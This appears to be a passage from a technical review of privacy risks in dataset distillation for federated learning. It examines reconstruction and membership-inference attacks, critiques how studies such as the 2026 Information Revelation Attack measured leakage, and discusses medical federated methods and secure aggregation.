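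Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a pretrained network computes from the two images. A score of 0 means the images are identical, and higher scores mean they are less alike. LPIPS is less sensitive to small shifts, but a network trained on everyday photographs may not capture a detail that identifies a patient in an X-ray.

Nearest-neighbour distance can use any of these measures. For each synthetic image, the tester reports the distance to the closest private record. This distance shrinks as the private dataset grows, even if nothing leaks. Averaging over the synthetic images can hide one exact copy among many abstract images, and if every image copies the same record, the average is tiny although only one person is exposed.

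These measures can rank attacks in the wrong order. In experiments by Wen and colleagues with 20,000 celebrity photographs, DeepDream, which adjusts pixels directly, had a PSNR of 14.0 dB and PLGMI 11.5 dB, although PLGMI's faces looked much better. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick the closest likeness of each of 1,000 people from six PLGMI reconstructions, made from models trained on 1,000 to 20,000 photographs. It chose the one from the smallest training set for 325 people and the one from the largest for 68, even though PSNR rose from 9.4 to 11.5 dB as the training set grew. Models trained on more photographs produce better faces in general but worse likenesses of the individual.

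Some researchers train a classifier on the recovered images and treat its accuracy as a measure of reconstruction. Wen and colleagues reject this measure, and give an example of generated images that look nothing like the training data but still train an accurate classifier. Distillation also optimises this accuracy, so every good distilled set would count as a successful reconstruction.

### The nearest-match comparison of 2022

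As evidence that distillation protects what they call visual privacy, Dong and colleagues compared synthetic faces with the most similar real photographs. They distilled CelebA photographs of 5,000 men and 5,000 women, at 64 by 64 pixels, using distribution matching initialized from random noise. For several synthetic faces, they found the three closest real photographs by pixel distance and the three closest by LPIPS. The real photographs had similar facial contours, but details such as eye shape differed. They concluded that the synthetic images had lost the private properties of the real ones, and that this explained why membership attacks failed.

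They reported no distances to photographs outside the private data, so the comparison cannot show whether the private matches were unusually close. They also showed only a few examples, so the rest of the set could contain a copy.

A blend of several people's photographs can leak information about all of them without looking like any of them. If a synthetic image is the plain average of $k$ private photographs, its MSE to each of them is $\sigma^2(1 - 1/k)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a pixel across the class. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the average of two photographs scores 15 dB against each, and the average of ten scores 12.5 dB. The class average scores 12 dB, so a nearest-match test would hardly distinguish it from the blend of ten. Yet an attacker who has nine of the ten photographs can subtract them and recover the tenth. This case is realistic, because Dong and colleagues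 themselves suggested that distilled images may be averages of small groups of similar photographs.

### Copies that a membership test misses

When trajectory matching starts from private photographs, the synthetic images visibly copy them. Zhao and Zhang know which photograph each synthetic image started from, so this resemblance does not depend on searching for a match afterwards. However, they detected only 1.51 per cent of the canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

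Their explanation is that the classifier memorises only the altered photograph, based on a comparison of its outputs for a synthetic image and for the canary it came from. The classifier classifies a photograph of a cat as a cat even when the private data label it "dog", much as it would if the photograph had never been in the private data. LiRA looks for a difference between the outputs with and without the photograph in the private data, so it finds little. Testers usually also query the model with flipped and slightly shifted copies of the record, but these changes do not resemble the ones distillation makes.

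The server, however, has the images and can see the cat. Zhao and Zhang say the method "entirely compromises" the privacy of the private data in this case, although they caution against using visual similarity to decide whether there is a leak. That caution does not help the defender here, because the client has sent the server a recognisable picture of a private record.

The server could also use the resemblance as a membership test, as Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK: Can Synthetic Images Replace Real Data?* They compared sharing synthetic images with sharing classifiers trained on them. Sharing classifiers often gave a better balance of accuracy and privacy for celebrity faces and photographs of skin conditions, but for chest X-rays some methods carried less risk when the images were shared.

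Zhao and Zhang also looked for copies in sets that had started from public images. For several synthetic images, they retrieved the three closest private records, using a copy-detection network that turns each image into 512 numbers. None of the retrieved records looked like the synthetic image, with either distribution matching or trajectory matching. Zhao and Zhang showed only selected images, but the result fits the near-chance detection rates for these sets.

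### Leaks that no one can see

Zhao and Zhang found the opposite case in data-free knowledge distillation, which is related to dataset distillation. A teacher network first trains on private data. A generator then makes images that match the statistics stored in the teacher's layers, and a student network learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on these images. The student never trains on private records, and the images look unlike the private ones, so people often describe the method as private.

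In one example, a synthetic image had an SSIM of only 0.1661 with a mislabelled private photograph, but the teacher's logits (its raw scores for the ten classes) for the two images had a correlation of nearly 0.999. Zhao and Zhang argue that the synthetic image triggers the teacher's memory of the mislabelled photograph, and that the student learns part of this memory by imitating the teacher.

The correlation alone is weak evidence because it compares only ten numbers, and any two images that the teacher classifies as "dog" with high confidence may produce similar scores. The membership test on the student is much stronger evidence. The student reached 92.09 per cent accuracy, and the attack detected 43.38 per cent of its canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The attack detected all of the canaries in a model trained directly on the private data.

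Checking only the student's predicted labels would have missed this. The teacher predicted the wrong label assigned to each canary every time, while the student did so for only 5.28 per cent of them. Training the teacher on a canary still raised the student's score for its wrong label, and LiRA can detect that increase even when another class scores highest.

This leak depends on a teacher that has memorised the private records. Distribution matching with untrained networks has no such teacher, so the result does not apply to it. The result is more relevant to methods such as SRe2L, which make the synthetic images from a classifier trained on the private data.

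### When distillation is reconstruction

Some theoretical work treats reconstruction and distillation as versions of the same problem. It begins with Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022), who showed in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* that an attacker can recover a significant share of a classifier's training images from its weights alone. In *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024) had trouble reproducing those results without careful tuning and designed a stronger attack. This stronger attack also needs the starting weights, which a federated server has because it sent them to the clients.

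The attack relies on a property of very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with their weights during training. If such a network trains to minimise squared error, its total change in weights is

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j \, \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x_j),$$

where $f_{\theta_0}$ is the network with its starting weights, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the private records and each $\alpha_j$ is a single number. Each record contributes one gradient. The attacker knows $\Delta\theta$ and searches for images and multipliers that add up to it, which is like gradient inversion for a whole training run.

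Loo and colleagues prove that a perfect match recovers the whole training set if the network is infinitely wide and all records, treated as vectors, have the same length. In the infinite-width limit, the mismatch becomes the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between distributions that also describes the distribution matching loss. The kernel here is the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two images by the inner product of their gradients. It is characteristic on records of equal length, so the discrepancy is zero only if the recovered images are the private ones.

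The attack was tested on fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 units each, trained on 20 to 500 images. For the widest networks, the best recovered digits and photographs were almost indistinguishable from the originals. The attack recovered fewer images from narrower networks. When a network with 1,024 units per layer was trained on 200 MNIST digits, quality dropped sharply after about the best 80 reconstructions. Recovered images were matched to originals by distance after the attack, which slightly favours the attacker, but chance matches could not produce near-perfect copies.

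The records with large multipliers were the easiest to recover. Loo and colleagues show that the multiplier $\alpha_j$ adds up the network's error on record $j$ over training, so records that take long to learn have large multipliers. These tend to be outliers, which are also the records most exposed to tracing attacks on averages. Deleting the 20 records that were easiest to recover made others easy to recover.

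The link to distillation appears when the attacker looks for fewer images than there are records. Loo and colleagues recovered 20 images from a network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. Most looked like class averages and a few looked like training photographs. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the attacker's loss with $M \le N$ images is

$$\big\| y_T - K_{TR}K_{RR}^{-1}y_R \big\|^2_{K_{TT}^{-1}} + \lambda.$$

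$T$ stands for the private records, $R$ for the recovered images, $K$ for the matrices of kernel values between them, and $y$ for their labels. The product $K_{TR}K_{RR}^{-1}y_R$ is what a network trained on the recovered images would predict for the private records. The first term is therefore that network's error on the private data. This is the loss that the distillation method KIP minimises, except that the subscript $K_{TT}^{-1}$ weights the private records by how little they resemble each other instead of equally. $\lambda$ is never negative and shrinks when the private records account for more of what is in the recovered images.

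The recovered images also worked as training data. The table gives the accuracy of networks with 4,096 units per layer, trained on 20 images made from 500. "Weighted KIP" minimises the loss above with direct access to the private records.

| Training images | MNIST, odd or even | CIFAR-10, animal or vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 private images | 92.9% | 75.1% |
| 20 random private images | 73.5% | 70.4% |
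| 20 from KIP | 57.4% | 35.3% |
| 20 from weighted KIP | 89.6% | 72.2% |
| 20 recovered from a network's weights | 88.5% | 72.0% |

On MNIST, an attacker with only the weights produced a distilled set almost as good as one made with access to the data. On CIFAR-10, the gain over random photographs was within the spread between runs.

The theorem covers KIP and infinitely wide networks, not the methods that federated clients usually run, but it suggests that the ratio of synthetic images to records determines whether this kind of distillation summarises the data or copies them. The design by Goetz and Tewari, in which the client optimises images until they reproduce its weight update, is close to the attack, except that the client runs it and sends the result. The paper that proves the theorem also mentions distillation as a possible defence against its attack, since a network trained on 20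 blended images is not trained directly on the 500 original records. That defence fails for any record that distillation copies into the synthetic set, as weighted KIP occasionally did.

Later work removes some of the attack's requirements. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) recovers training data from kernel models by querying them, without access to their parameters. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) gives recovery guarantees for networks of finite width. Neither starts from a distilled set. Ordinary deep networks also rarely train in the near-linear way the theory assumes. Loo and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, fine-tuned on one to five photographs per class, and recovered some of the photographs at limited quality.

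### Tests with a decoder

Another approach is to train a network to turn distilled images back into originals. Razi, Chalapathi and Hassija (2025), in *Reconstruction resilient privacy-aware dataset distillation using feature distribution matching technique*, used an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then decodes that code into an image. They distilled three medical collections: chest X-rays for pneumonia, chest X-rays for COVID-19 and brain scans for tumours. They compared distribution matching, gradient matching and their own method, DDM, which generates candidates with a diffusion model and then adjusts them by distribution matching.

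They trained a separate autoencoder for ten passes for each version of the data and measured how well its output matched. They report SSIM and PSNR in the table and interpret lower values as better privacy.

| Images | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Brain tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76, 21.5 dB | 0.90, 25.5 dB | 0.70, 21.2 dB |
| Distribution matching | 0.37, 14.8 dB | 0.22, 13.7 dB | 0.21, 14.4 dB |
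| Gradient matching | 0.45, 19.1 dB | 0.29, 18.9 dB | 0.41, 19.3 dB |
| DDM | 0.18, 15.5 dB | 0.24, 13.5 dB | 0.22, 14.6 dB |

Razi and colleagues conclude that distillation removes much of the sensitive detail. However, an autoencoder trained on distilled images learns to rebuild those images, and nothing in the procedure teaches it which private record a distilled image came from. A low score may only mean that the distilled images are noisy and hard to compress.

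The number of images probably matters too. The original pneumonia collection has 12,229 X-rays. In batches of 32, ten passes over it give the autoencoder about 3,800 updates, while ten passes over a distilled set of 100 images would give it 40. An autoencoder trained on 100 unaltered patient X-rays would also do badly, so sending those X-rays would look private by this test. Razi and colleagues did not include this control.

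Their membership tests have a similar weakness. Against classifiers trained on the original images, the attack had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.54, so distillation had almost no measured leak to reduce. For gradient matching on the COVID-19 images, the AUC was 0.65, higher than for the originals.

A decoder could provide a real test if the tester distilled many datasets that differ in one known record, trained the decoder to output that record from the distilled set, and then applied it to a distilled set whose corresponding record it had never seen. Balle and colleagues use this design with model weights instead of distilled images. The test would be slow because every training example would need its own distillation run. Chen, Zhu and colleagues instead rebuild a private model from the distilled set and then invert that model.

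### What a sound test needs

A sound test fixes its target before the attack begins. Otherwise, the attacker can generate thousands of candidates and the tester can keep whichever is closest to a private record, but that choice relies on the data the attack is supposed to recover. Wen and colleagues let an attacker choose among candidates only if the choice does not use the private data.

The test also needs a baseline, meaning the best guess possible from public data alone. Chest X-rays are framed alike, so the baseline may be high. If pixels vary by only 0.1 around a public average, that average scores 20 dB against every patient, and a reconstruction at 19 dB reveals nothing measurable by PSNR. For varied photographs, a score of 19 dB could indicate a serious leak. The PSNR and SSIM scores that Zhang, Liu and Wang report for FedSD2C also need to be compared with such a baseline.

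Wen and colleagues tested whether attacks merely repeat the attacker's own data. They replaced the extra images that some attacks rely on with less similar ones, such as CIFAR-100 instead of images like those in CIFAR-10. The attacks that use generators became only moderately worse, so part of what they recovered came from the model. They also added a 16-by-16-pixel black square to the corner of some training photographs. DeepInversion, an attack that uses no outside images, reproduced the square, so the square must have come from the model.

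To test a distilled set, a tester could plant a different mark in each of several records and look for the marks in the synthetic images. As with canaries, the tester should choose the most exposed records and score each one separately. The mislabelled canaries that suit membership tests are less useful here, because a cat labelled "dog" is still an ordinary picture of a cat, with no distinctive feature to look for. A mark would survive almost intact in a synthetic image that started from the marked record. If the images started from noise, the mark would be visible only in a small class. In the linear version of distribution matching, a black square in the corner of one of ten records darkens that corner of the class average by up to a tenth of the pixel range, which a person could see by averaging the synthetic images.

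## Rebuilding the private model from a distilled set

The server can also train a network on the distilled images, which is their intended use. It can then inspect that network layer by layer and test how it responds to any record the server suspects the client of holding. Trajectory matching may make this especially revealing, because the client adjusts the images until training on them changes a network's weights much as training on the private records changed the weights of the client's own networks.

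### How the images store a training path

The client saves the weights of its expert networks after every pass over the private records. In each distillation step, it picks an expert and a saved point $t$ at random and copies the expert's weights at that point, $\theta^*_t$, into a "student" network. The student trains for $N$ steps on the synthetic images and ends with weights $\hat\theta_{t+N}$. From the same starting weights, the expert had trained for $M$ steps on the private records, where $M$ is much larger than $N$, and reached $\theta^*_{t+M}$. Cazenavette and colleagues minimise

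$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N} - \theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}.$$

The numerator measures how far the student's final parameters are from the expert's, and the denominator measures how far the expert's parameters moved. The client backpropagates this loss through all $N$ student steps and changes the pixels to reduce it. In the tests by Zhao and Zhang, 100 steps on synthetic images had to match the effect of two passes over the private data.

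Suppose a network has a single weight. Early in training, the expert moves it from 2.0 to 3.0 and the student moves it only to 2.7, so the loss is $0.3^2/1.0^2 = 0.09$. Late in training, the expert might move it only from 5.0 to 5.1, and a student that starts at 5.0 and reaches 5.07 also has a loss of 0.09. Small late movements therefore count as much as large early ones. This matters for privacy because networks tend to memorise unusual records late in training.

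The original method leaves out the late stages of training because the weights hardly change there, but this also leaves out much of the memorisation. Later methods include more of the late stages. Guo and colleagues found that large distilled sets improve when they match late stages and tend to get worse when they match early ones. *SelMatch* (Lee and Chung, 2024) lets the student start as late as epoch 80, compared with epoch 40 or earlier in the original method.

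A new network trained on the finished set starts from fresh random weights, which are not on any expert's training path. It may behave like an expert without having the same weights. Researchers usually judge this similarity by accuracy. With 1,000 images per class, a network trained on a CIFAR-10 set made by DATM reached 85.5 per cent, compared with 84.8 for one trained on the real images. But two networks with equal accuracy can respond differently to a particular photograph, and membership inference depends on those individual responses.

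### The three stages of the attack

Chen, Zhu and colleagues designed the Information Revelation Attack against a client that publishes its distilled set. The attacker has the set and some auxiliary data resembling the private records, but does not know which distillation method or network architecture the client used.

The attacker first infers the method and architecture. Chen and colleagues considered five trajectory-matching methods and four architectures, 20 combinations in all. For each combination, the attacker distils sets from the auxiliary data, trains networks on them and records the loss after each epoch. The loss curves differ in shape between combinations, and the attacker trains a small classifier to tell them apart. On unseen curves, the classifier picked the right combination more than 75 per cent of the time in most settings, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

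Chen and colleagues support this stage with a theorem that two networks have nearly identical loss curves if they start from the same weights and train on nearly identical datasets. The theorem could explain why curves from one combination resemble each other, but not why curves from different combinations differ. The bound in the proof is also very loose, because it grows at each step by a factor that depends on the number of weights. For ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million weights, the factor is about 200 at a learning rate of 0.01, even if the constants that limit how fast the network's outputs and gradients change are only 1. After 100 steps, the bound allows the two networks to differ by practically any amount.

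A federated server can usually skip this stage, since it normally chooses the method and the architecture itself.

In the membership stage, the attacker trains a local network on the distilled set and feeds it records from the auxiliary data. For each record, the attacker collects the outputs of every layer. A second, three-layer classifier learns from these outputs to label records as members or non-members. Unlike LiRA, this attack does not need shadow models for each record.

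The last stage generates images with a pair of diffusion networks, one of which predicts the noise in a corrupted image while the other predicts the clean image. They train on the auxiliary data with two additional losses. The classification loss rewards images that the local network assigns to the requested class. The trajectory loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{\|\eta\,\nabla \ell(c, h(\hat{x}; \tau_i))\|^2}{\|\tau_{i+1} - \tau_i\|^2},$$

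where $\hat{x}$ is the generated image, $c$ its class, $h$ the local network, $\tau_i$ that network's weights after epoch $i$, and $\eta$ the learning rate.

Chen and colleagues intend this loss to make the generated images reproduce the training path stored in the distilled set. But the formula does not compare the direction of the image's gradient with the direction in which the weights moved. The loss falls to zero when the gradient is zero, which happens when the local network is already certain of the image's class. In practice, it favors typical images of a class, much as the classification loss does.

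### Leakage and the quality of the distilled set

Chen and colleagues report their highest membership scores on CIFAR-10. On a set of 1,000 images per class that SelMatch distilled with a ResNet-18, the attack had an AUC of 0.98 and a TPR of 74.8% at 0.1% FPR. The table below gives their results for sets of the same size distilled with ConvNet, a small convolutional network. FTD and SeqMatch are also variants of trajectory matching. The last column gives the accuracy that Lee and Chung report for sets of this size. Both studies trained a ResNet-18 on the finished sets.

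| Method | Accuracy in the attack study | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Accuracy in the SelMatch study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT | 63.9% | 0.88 | 19.5% | 86.1% |
| SeqMatch | 74.2% | 0.92 | 29.6% | – |
| FTD | 75.4% | 0.95 | 46.4% | 85.6% |
| DATM | 81.7% | 0.98 | 77.6% | 87.6% |
| SelMatch | 82.6% | 0.97 | 73.7% | 90.4% |

Detection mostly rises with accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good distilled set probably cannot be private, because the information that makes it useful also exposes the records. The pattern is weaker within a single method. When they increased the size of DATM sets made with a ResNet-18 from 100 to 1,000 images per class, accuracy rose from 76.4 to 82.5 per cent while detection fell slightly, from 76.0 to 72.7. The MTT sets that Zhao and Zhang started from public images are another exception, with fairly high accuracy but detection close to chance.

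The distilled sets in the attack study were poor, especially those made by MTT. Lee and Chung found that 1,000 random real photographs per class gave 85.6 per cent accuracy, more than 20 points above the study's MTT set. Chen and colleagues distilled only 80 per cent of CIFAR-10's training images, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. The MTT figures may therefore be a poor guide to a well-made MTT set.

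SelMatch, the method behind the headline figure, starts from real images of a suitable difficulty, changes the easier ones through distillation and leaves the harder ones unaltered. The best share to leave unaltered grows with the size of the distilled set. A federated client using SelMatch would therefore send the server some of its harder private photographs unaltered, and these are often the most distinctive.

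These unaltered records cannot explain most of the detections, however. The private data had 4,000 images per class, so a distilled set with 1,000 per class can start from at most a quarter of them, but the attack found three quarters of all members. The DATM set with 100 images per class could start from only 2.5 per cent, so if the tested members were a fair sample, the attack must have found about 75 per cent of the records that were not starting images. Zhao and Zhang detected 0.24 per cent of such records with DATM, but those records were mislabelled canaries.

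The rates are also high compared with attacks on networks trained directly on private data. At the same false positive rate, LiRA detected 8.4 per cent of members in an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, about a ninth of the share this attack detected through a distilled set. A distilled set could reveal more than a single finished network does because it draws on many experts at many stages of training, and the new attack uses more information than LiRA. Even so, the difference is large enough to justify a close look at how Chen and colleagues ran the test.

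They attribute the high rates to the local network ending up with weights similar to the client's, which lets the attacker look inside what was a black box. But they used a ResNet-18 as the local network in every experiment, whichever architecture the client had used. A ResNet-18 cannot have the same weights as a ConvNet, because its layers are different. The attack still worked about as well on sets distilled with ConvNet, AlexNet and VGG-11 as on those distilled with ResNet-18, so something other than matching weights must account for its success.

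### Members that nobody distilled

Chen and colleagues randomly split CIFAR-10's training images, distilled 80 per cent, and put the other 20 per cent (10,000 images) into the auxiliary data "as the member samples". The rest of the auxiliary data came from CINIC-10. If this description is accurate, the classifier learned to recognise members from images that were never in the private data. Its non-member examples presumably came from CINIC-10.

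A classifier trained this way can hardly learn to recognise membership, because its labels contain no information about which images the client distilled. It can learn to tell CIFAR-10 from CINIC-10, in which case it would label the private images as members because they come from CIFAR-10, and would do the same for CIFAR-10 images the client never had.

The wording may be imprecise, and the 10,000 images may have been part of the private data. In that case the labels were correct, but the attacker started with 10,000 of the client's records, which contradicts the stated threat model, where the attacker has no access to the private data.

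Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) warn in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* that the ImageNet photographs in CINIC-10 may have a different distribution from the CIFAR-10 images. The colour intensities are very similar, but the ImageNet images are noisier and less reliably cropped and centred, and some show things CIFAR-10 would not include, such as cows and goats in the deer class.

The reported rates rule out the possibility that the non-members in the final test were CINIC-10 images with the CIFAR-10 part left in. CINIC-10's training split has 90,000 images, of which 20,000 are CIFAR-10 training images. About 16,000 of those would have been in the private data. An attack that finds 74.8 per cent of members would flag about 12,000 of them, and the tester would count these as false positives. The false positive rate would then be at least 13 per cent, or about 7 per cent with CINIC-10's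 test split, instead of the reported 0.1 per cent.

The non-members were therefore either CINIC-10's ImageNet photographs or images from another source, such as CIFAR-10's own test set. Chen and colleagues do not say which. If the non-members were ImageNet photographs, the attack could score highly without detecting membership. If they were CIFAR-10 test images, the result would be strong evidence of a leak, but it is hard to see how a classifier trained on the labels described could have produced it.

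When Chen and colleagues gave the classifier only the local network's final outputs, without its hidden layers, detection on CIFAR-10 fell from 53.1 to 3.3 per cent for a SelMatch set with 100 images per class. (They say this set was made with a ResNet-18, but their main results give 45.7 per cent for that setting.) On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, detection fell from 9.7 to 0.4 per cent. They attribute the drop to the loss of access to the network's internals. It could also occur because early layers respond to properties such as sharpness and noise, which can show which collection an image came from, while the final outputs mostly describe its class.

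The results on other datasets suggest a difference between collections. The table compares SelMatch sets distilled with a ResNet-18, each containing a tenth as many images as the original training data.

| Private data | Auxiliary data | Classes | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 10 | 85.3% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | An online extension of CIFAR-100 | 100 | 49.3% | 21.7% |
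| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet | 200 | 41.8% | 16.1% |

Detection was lowest for Tiny ImageNet, which is a downsized sample of ImageNet, so its auxiliary images come from the same source. A real leak might have produced the opposite pattern, because these datasets have only about 500 images per class, and Chen, Geng and colleagues found in their benchmark that leakage was greater with smaller classes and with more classes. But the networks were much less accurate on the harder datasets, so the comparison is inconclusive.

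Mistakes of this kind are common in membership inference. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight published test sets whose members and non-members came from different distributions. On each one, a "blind" attack that does not use the model beat the best published attack that does. On a collection of Wikipedia pages, a classifier based only on word counts found 94.7 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, compared with 43.2 per cent for the best attack that used the model. They also warn that two collections that are similar on average may still differ in their outliers, which can be enough to produce a high true positive rate at a low false positive rate. Chen and colleagues cite this work but report no blind baseline.

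### Images of the right class

For the generation stage, Chen and colleagues count an image as a recovered member if a classifier trained on the real data assigns it to the requested class. By this measure, the attack succeeded for up to 95 per cent of images on CIFAR-10, up to 63 per cent on CIFAR-100 and up to 37 per cent on Tiny ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, this only requires a classifier to recognise the image as one of ten kinds of thing. A good CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labels about 95 per cent of photographs it has never seen, so photographs of cats and trucks unrelated to any client's data would score as well as the attack's best result. The score shows that the attacker can produce typical images of a class, which is the weaker sense of reconstruction by attack. It does not show that the attacker recovered any client's record.

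Chen and colleagues also measured the distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, using a classifier's internal features. Adding the two extra losses reduced the average distance from 1,048 to 489. They did not measure the distance from unseen CIFAR-10 photographs to the private ones, so it is unclear whether 489 is unusually small.

The score is unreliable even when each class is one person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) collected faces that attacks had generated for a particular person but that did not look like that person. A second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the one under attack, still assigned 74 to 98 per cent of these faces to the intended person, compared with less than 1 per cent of unrelated real faces. Optimising images against one classifier produces patterns that other classifiers with the same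 task also respond to, even when people see no resemblance.

Ho and colleagues then used Google's Gemini 2.0 to check whether each generated face showed the right person, in 27 combinations of attack, model and data. On pairs of real photographs, Gemini correctly matched the same person 94 per cent of the time and wrongly matched different people 4 per cent of the time. The standard score counted up to 99 per cent of the failed reconstructions as successes. In one case, where the attack used a public collection of faces from works of art, the success rate was 72.5 per cent by the standard score but 1.6 per cent when measured with Gemini.

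The generation stage of the Information Revelation Attack is open to the same error, because its images are optimised against a local network and then evaluated with a classifier that has the same ten classes. The images look realistic, but they would even if the distilled set had revealed nothing, because the diffusion networks were trained on realistic auxiliary photographs.

### Two studies, very different rates

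For sets of 1,000 images per class distilled with ConvNet, the attack of 2026 detected 19.5 per cent of members with MTT and 77.6 per cent with DATM. In 2025, Zhao and Zhang had detected 1.51 and 1.29 per cent for sets of the same size, made with the same kind of network. The rates differ by a factor of about 13 for MTT and 60 for DATM. The studies differ in many other ways:

| | 2025 test | 2026 attack |
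|---|---|---|
| Records tested as members | Mislabelled canaries | Ordinary images |
| Non-members | The same canaries, in runs that left them out | Not stated |
| Private records | About 49,750 | 40,000 |
| What the attacker sees | Final outputs | Outputs of every layer |
| Attack | LiRA with 31 other distilled sets | A classifier trained on auxiliary data |
| Accuracy with MTT | 81.8% | 63.9% |
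| Accuracy with DATM | 84.5% | 81.7% |

Some of these differences could make the 2025 rates too low. LiRA used only the final outputs, but someone who trains a network on the distilled set can see every layer. Mislabelled canaries may also be a poor test of DATM, because its filter probably kept most of them out of the starting images.

The size of the private data probably doesn't matter much, since 4,000 images per class is close to 5,000. The quality of the sets does not explain the gap either, because the 2026 MTT sets were far less accurate than the 2025 sets and should have leaked less if leakage rises with quality.

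The two studies' results are nearly the same when both attacks use only final outputs. On CIFAR-10, the 2026 attack detected 3.3 per cent of members, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 per cent in the 2025 study, although the 3.3 per cent is for a smaller SelMatch set. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from what the hidden layers reveal, which could be whether an image was a member or only which collection it came from.

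### An experiment that would settle it

Running the trained attack on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would be a quick check of whether it detects membership or only recognises CIFAR-10 images, provided its classifier had not trained on them. This would need no new distillation. At the threshold that gave a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent in the original test, the attack should flag about 10 of these images if it detects membership. If it only recognises CIFAR-10 images, it should flag about three quarters of them, the same share as for the private images.

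A full experiment would start with one collection of records and put each in the private data with probability one half, as in the standard membership game, so that members and non-members differ only by chance. The tester would distil the private records with MTT, DATM and SelMatch and use the rest as non-members. The attacker should learn to detect membership from its own distilled sets, made from other images, never from the client's records.

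The tester would then repeat the attack with a distilled set made from entirely different images, keeping the same test records and labels. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes this control for models trained on tables. None of the records labelled as members were used to make the replacement set, so any success against it must come from differences between the member and non-member records. The tester would count only success above this baseline as a leak.

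To compare the two studies, the tester should run LiRA and the hidden-layer attack on the same distilled sets, and score both on ordinary images and on canaries. The tester should report detection rates separately for starting images, SelMatch's unaltered photographs, and all other records. The tester should also vary how late in the experts' training the matching goes, because a leak through memorisation should grow as the matching includes later stages.

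If the hidden-layer attack's success rate falls to a few per cent under these conditions, the 2026 rates mostly measured the difference between collections. If the attack still finds most of the records that were never used as starting images, the leak comes from trajectory matching itself, so a client could not prevent it by starting from public images.

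## What the server sees, and what federated methods have tested

Most tests so far distilled a whole benchmark with thousands of records per class. An attack is easier in federated learning because each client distils only its own records, which may be very few, and the server knows which client sent each distilled set.

### Small classes and visible counts

*Federated Distillation for Whole Slide Image via Gaussian-Mixture Feature Alignment* (Jing, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses medical data in which some clients hold very little. One dataset, TCGA-IDH, contains scanned brain tumour slides from eight medical centres and is used to predict whether a tumour has an IDH gene mutation. The largest centre has 292 slides without the mutation and 119 with it, but three other centres have only 8, 4 and 3 without it.

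FedWSIDD, a method for such slides, makes ten synthetic slides per class. At the centre with three real slides in a class, the synthetic slides outnumber the real ones by more than three to one. The averaging argument holds only when there are many real records for each synthetic one. The synthetic set is still smaller in total because each real slide contains thousands of small patches, but it summarises data from at most three people.

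In FedHD, Jing and colleagues' method, a client makes one synthetic slide for each real slide and uploads it with its label, so the server can count the client's slides by label. If a centre has 3 slides without the mutation and 45 with it, the server can tell from the labels that 94 per cent of its slides come from tumours with the mutation. Anyone who knows this percentage and learns that a patient's slide is in the centre's data can usually guess the patient's mutation status correctly, without looking at the synthetic slides.

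A fixed quota per class hides the counts, but the server still sees which classes a client has. FedSD2C, by Zhang and colleagues, hides slightly more. As written, its selection algorithm sends nothing for a class with fewer images than the quota, so the smallest classes stay private. But if a class only just meets the quota, the client sends an altered patch from every image in it.

A server that knows the sender can also try to work out which client holds a record. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of non-member in federated learning, records that no client holds and records that belong to a different client. It studied clients that share model updates and found that when only some clients use a defense, the defended clients' records become easier to tell apart from those of undefended clients. A server with a separate distilled set from each hospital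 could compare a patient's record with each set and work out where the patient was treated.

### New sets every round

In FedDM, clients distil new images in every round, so the server can compare each set with the last. Suppose a clinic has nine patients in a class in one round and ten in the next. In the linear version of distribution matching, the server can calculate the exact class average both times. If a pixel averages 0.42 over nine patients and 0.43 over ten, the new patient's value is

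$$10 \times 0.43 - 9 \times 0.42 = 0.52.$$

The server needs the number of patients, which the labels in a design like FedHD provide. It also needs precise averages, because the subtraction multiplies any error by roughly the size of the class. With ten patients, an error of 0.01 in each average can shift the result by 0.19, which still leaves a rough picture, but with a thousand, the same error would make the result useless.

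When the private records stay the same between rounds, each new synthetic set is another measurement of them. If the errors from random networks and batches are independent between rounds, averaging over 20 rounds reduces the error by a factor of about 4.5.

The evidence that repeated observation helps attackers comes from ordinary federated learning. Bai and colleagues describe attacks that track a record's loss across the models saved in every round, and report that these attacks defeat defences designed to protect only the final model. In their example without a defence, the gap in average loss between members and non-members widened considerably after about 60 rounds. They did not test distilled sets, where both the images and the model change each round.

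FedSD2C and FedHD avoid this problem by having each client upload only once. The protection lasts until the hospitals repeat the process with updated data.

### Why separate sets do not fit secure aggregation

Clients that share model updates can use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of their messages. Suppose two hospitals want to send the numbers 3 and 5. They agree on a secret random number, say 1,000, which one adds and the other subtracts. The server receives 1,003 and −995, which sum to 8. Real protocols use secret numbers so large and random that each message on its own looks like noise. Ordinary federated learning still works because the server needs only the average update.

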